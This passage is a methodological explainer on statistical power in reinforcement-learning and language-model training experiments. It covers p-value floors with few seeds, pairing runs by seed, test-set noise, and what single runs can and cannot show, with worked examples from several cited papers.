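*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* compares its method with 14 alternatives on a series of navigation tasks, using seven shared seeds and two main measures. In 27 of the 28 comparisons, the method won on every seed and the p-value was 0.016, the lowest the test can give with seven seeds. A Bonferroni correction for 28 comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0018, and the test needs at least 11 seeds to reach it.

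The test and the interval disagree in one of the same paper's results. On a series of robot tasks, its method beat learning from scratch with a p-value of 0.062, but the 95% bootstrap interval for the lead was 0.02 to 0.12, which excludes zero. With seven differences, a percentile bootstrap interval is only about three quarters as wide as a t-interval, so the exact test is safer to rely on.

The floor also affects AdaStop when batches are very small. With one run per batch, shuffling labels within a batch can only flip the sign of one difference, so AdaStop becomes a sign-flip test and should need six batches before it can reject at the 0.05 level. Mathieu and colleagues' power table lists 0.28 with four batches and 0.47 with five, which conflicts with the paper's own formula for the thresholds, so the table is not a sound basis for choosing such small designs.

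### Pairing runs by seed

Sharing seeds raises the floor on the p-value, but it also makes a comparison more precise when the two algorithms' scores on the same seed are correlated. With equal run-to-run standard deviations $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ seeds is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

Running two algorithms on shared seeds has the same effect as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on the same seed. With a correlation of 0.9, ten shared seeds are as precise as 100 independent runs of each algorithm.

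Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, which matters when there are few runs. Five pairs leave 4, compared with 8 for two independent groups of five, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.31 to 2.78. By this calculation, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten.

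Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used a simulated economy of 100 households in which a government learns its tax policy by reinforcement learning. Sharma ran two versions on the same 22 seeds, one in which the government could also pay a universal basic income and one in which it could not. The correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome measured.

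In one comparison, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For average income, the independent interval was ten times as wide as the paired one.

Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding basic income changes the policy slightly within that regime. In support of this, average income with and without basic income on the same seed typically differed by less than 15% of the variation across seeds.

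These correlations are probably near the upper end of what researchers can expect, because the two versions differed in little more than one policy instrument. The evidence also comes from a single simulator. Two different algorithms often use random numbers in a different order, so the same seed soon leads them to different experiences. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated runs of a single algorithm, DER, with the same seeds on GPUs, even those scores were barely correlated. There is therefore little reason to expect DER's scores to correlate with another algorithm's on the same seed.

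Before pairing a very small number of runs, researchers should check that the likely correlation between paired runs is high enough to make up for the lost degrees of freedom. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance of the difference. Researchers should also choose between the paired and independent analyses before they see the results.

A comparison is stronger when paired runs share more than the seed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why language models sometimes improve when training rewards their answers at random. They took two checkpoints of the same model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, and trained each 16 times. In each pair of runs, both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers, with the same random rewards and the same starting values for the weights that training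 could change. Differences in the answers or rewards therefore cannot explain a difference between the checkpoints' results.

When both checkpoints learned from answers written by the earlier one, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. But the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, which accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points its 16 runs gained in total. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. If the other 15 paired differences roughly cancel out, about half of all sign combinations give a total at least as large as the observed one, and a sign-flip test on the mean would give a p-value near 0.5. When both learned from the later checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. This result depends much less on a single run, since the later checkpoint's average gain is still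 11.7 points without its best run.

### Language-model training has two kinds of noise

Training a language model by reinforcement learning is expensive, and published gains are often small. The earlier figures of 16, 44 and 99 runs per method for detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 percentage points come from the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). They are based on a measured run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, and confirming a 2-point gain therefore takes nearly 200 runs across the two methods. A t-test with five runs per method reliably detects only gaps of about 10 points or more, and one with three runs needs a gap of about 15. A table in the book rates a 5-point gain from three runs as "suggestive", which is generous, because a test with three runs has a power of only 0.12 to detect a gain of one standard deviation.

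The standard deviation behind these figures must measure how much scores vary between complete training runs. Verma warns against common substitutes: variation between checkpoints of one run, uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, and variation between individual prompts. None of these shows how much the score would change if researchers trained the model again.

The random choice of test questions also adds noise. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy on $m$ randomly chosen questions is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. The table combines this error with a true run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, assuming that each run is tested on its own random sample of questions. The last column gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a 5-point gain.

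| Test questions | 95% margin for one trained model | Total standard deviation | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | 9.7 points | 60 |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 7.1 points | 32 |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 5.5 points | 19 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 5.2 points | 18 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 points | 16 |

Increasing the test set from 36 questions to 500 cuts the number of runs needed by two thirds, and testing usually takes far less compute than training. Beyond 500, more questions hardly help, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from training. If every run answers the same questions, some of the test noise cancels, so small test sets raise the number of runs needed by less than the table suggests.

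Verma gives an example of how small test sets can mislead. A checkpoint of a model trained to use a search engine scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions. On sets of 500, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and it lost its apparent lead over the other checkpoints from the same run.

Researchers can also reduce the variation between runs. In Verma's experiments, training with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the standard deviation of training at the usual precision. Because the number of runs needed depends on the variance, this cut the estimate from 56 runs to about seven. This helps only if the compressed model learns equally well. Verma had claimed that it did, based on one seed, but withdrew the claim after applying the run-count calculation to his own past results.

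### When only one run is affordable

With one run per method and a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A new method that is truly 2 points better will still score lower 39% of the time. This falls to 24% for a true gain of 5 points and 8% for a gain of 10 points. A single run can therefore support a claim about a very large gain, but only if researchers know from earlier work how much such runs vary.

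A confidence interval over test questions does not solve this problem, because it describes only the one trained model.

Verma accepts a single run for quantities that average over many separate measurements. His example is a technique that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens, or pieces of text, at once. The share of drafted tokens that the main model accepted varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across settings, from which he inferred a margin of about 2 points. This was measured on a finished system, with no new training. He rejects single runs for a 2-point gain in accuracy, and for any claim that a method is stable, because stability concerns variation between runs.

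An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* reported 0 out of 14 across four attempts to train an agent to click on a particular target, and concluded that this kind of training could not fix the problem. The paper withdrew the claim, which rested on too few runs, after the five runs described earlier had success rates ranging from 0.00 to 0.86. In a later check, single runs for some skills missed the true average by as much as 0.34 to 0.42 in the worst tenth of cases. Another repair, which taught the agent to produce a specific token, was stable across seeds.

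In the same paper, the untrained model never produced the target behavior, across more than 12 training runs' worth of comparisons, so even a few successes after training show that training had an effect. Measuring the size of that effect takes repeated runs.

A similar distinction applies to Mao and colleagues' results. One run that rises from 13.5% to 80% is enough to show that training with random rewards can greatly improve a model, although it doesn't show how often this happens. Showing that something doesn't happen takes many more runs. When Mao and colleagues replaced the whole prompt with random tokens, accuracy started at 20.5% and none of 32 runs scored above 23%. Even with this result, at 95% confidence, large gains could still occur in up to about 9% of runs.
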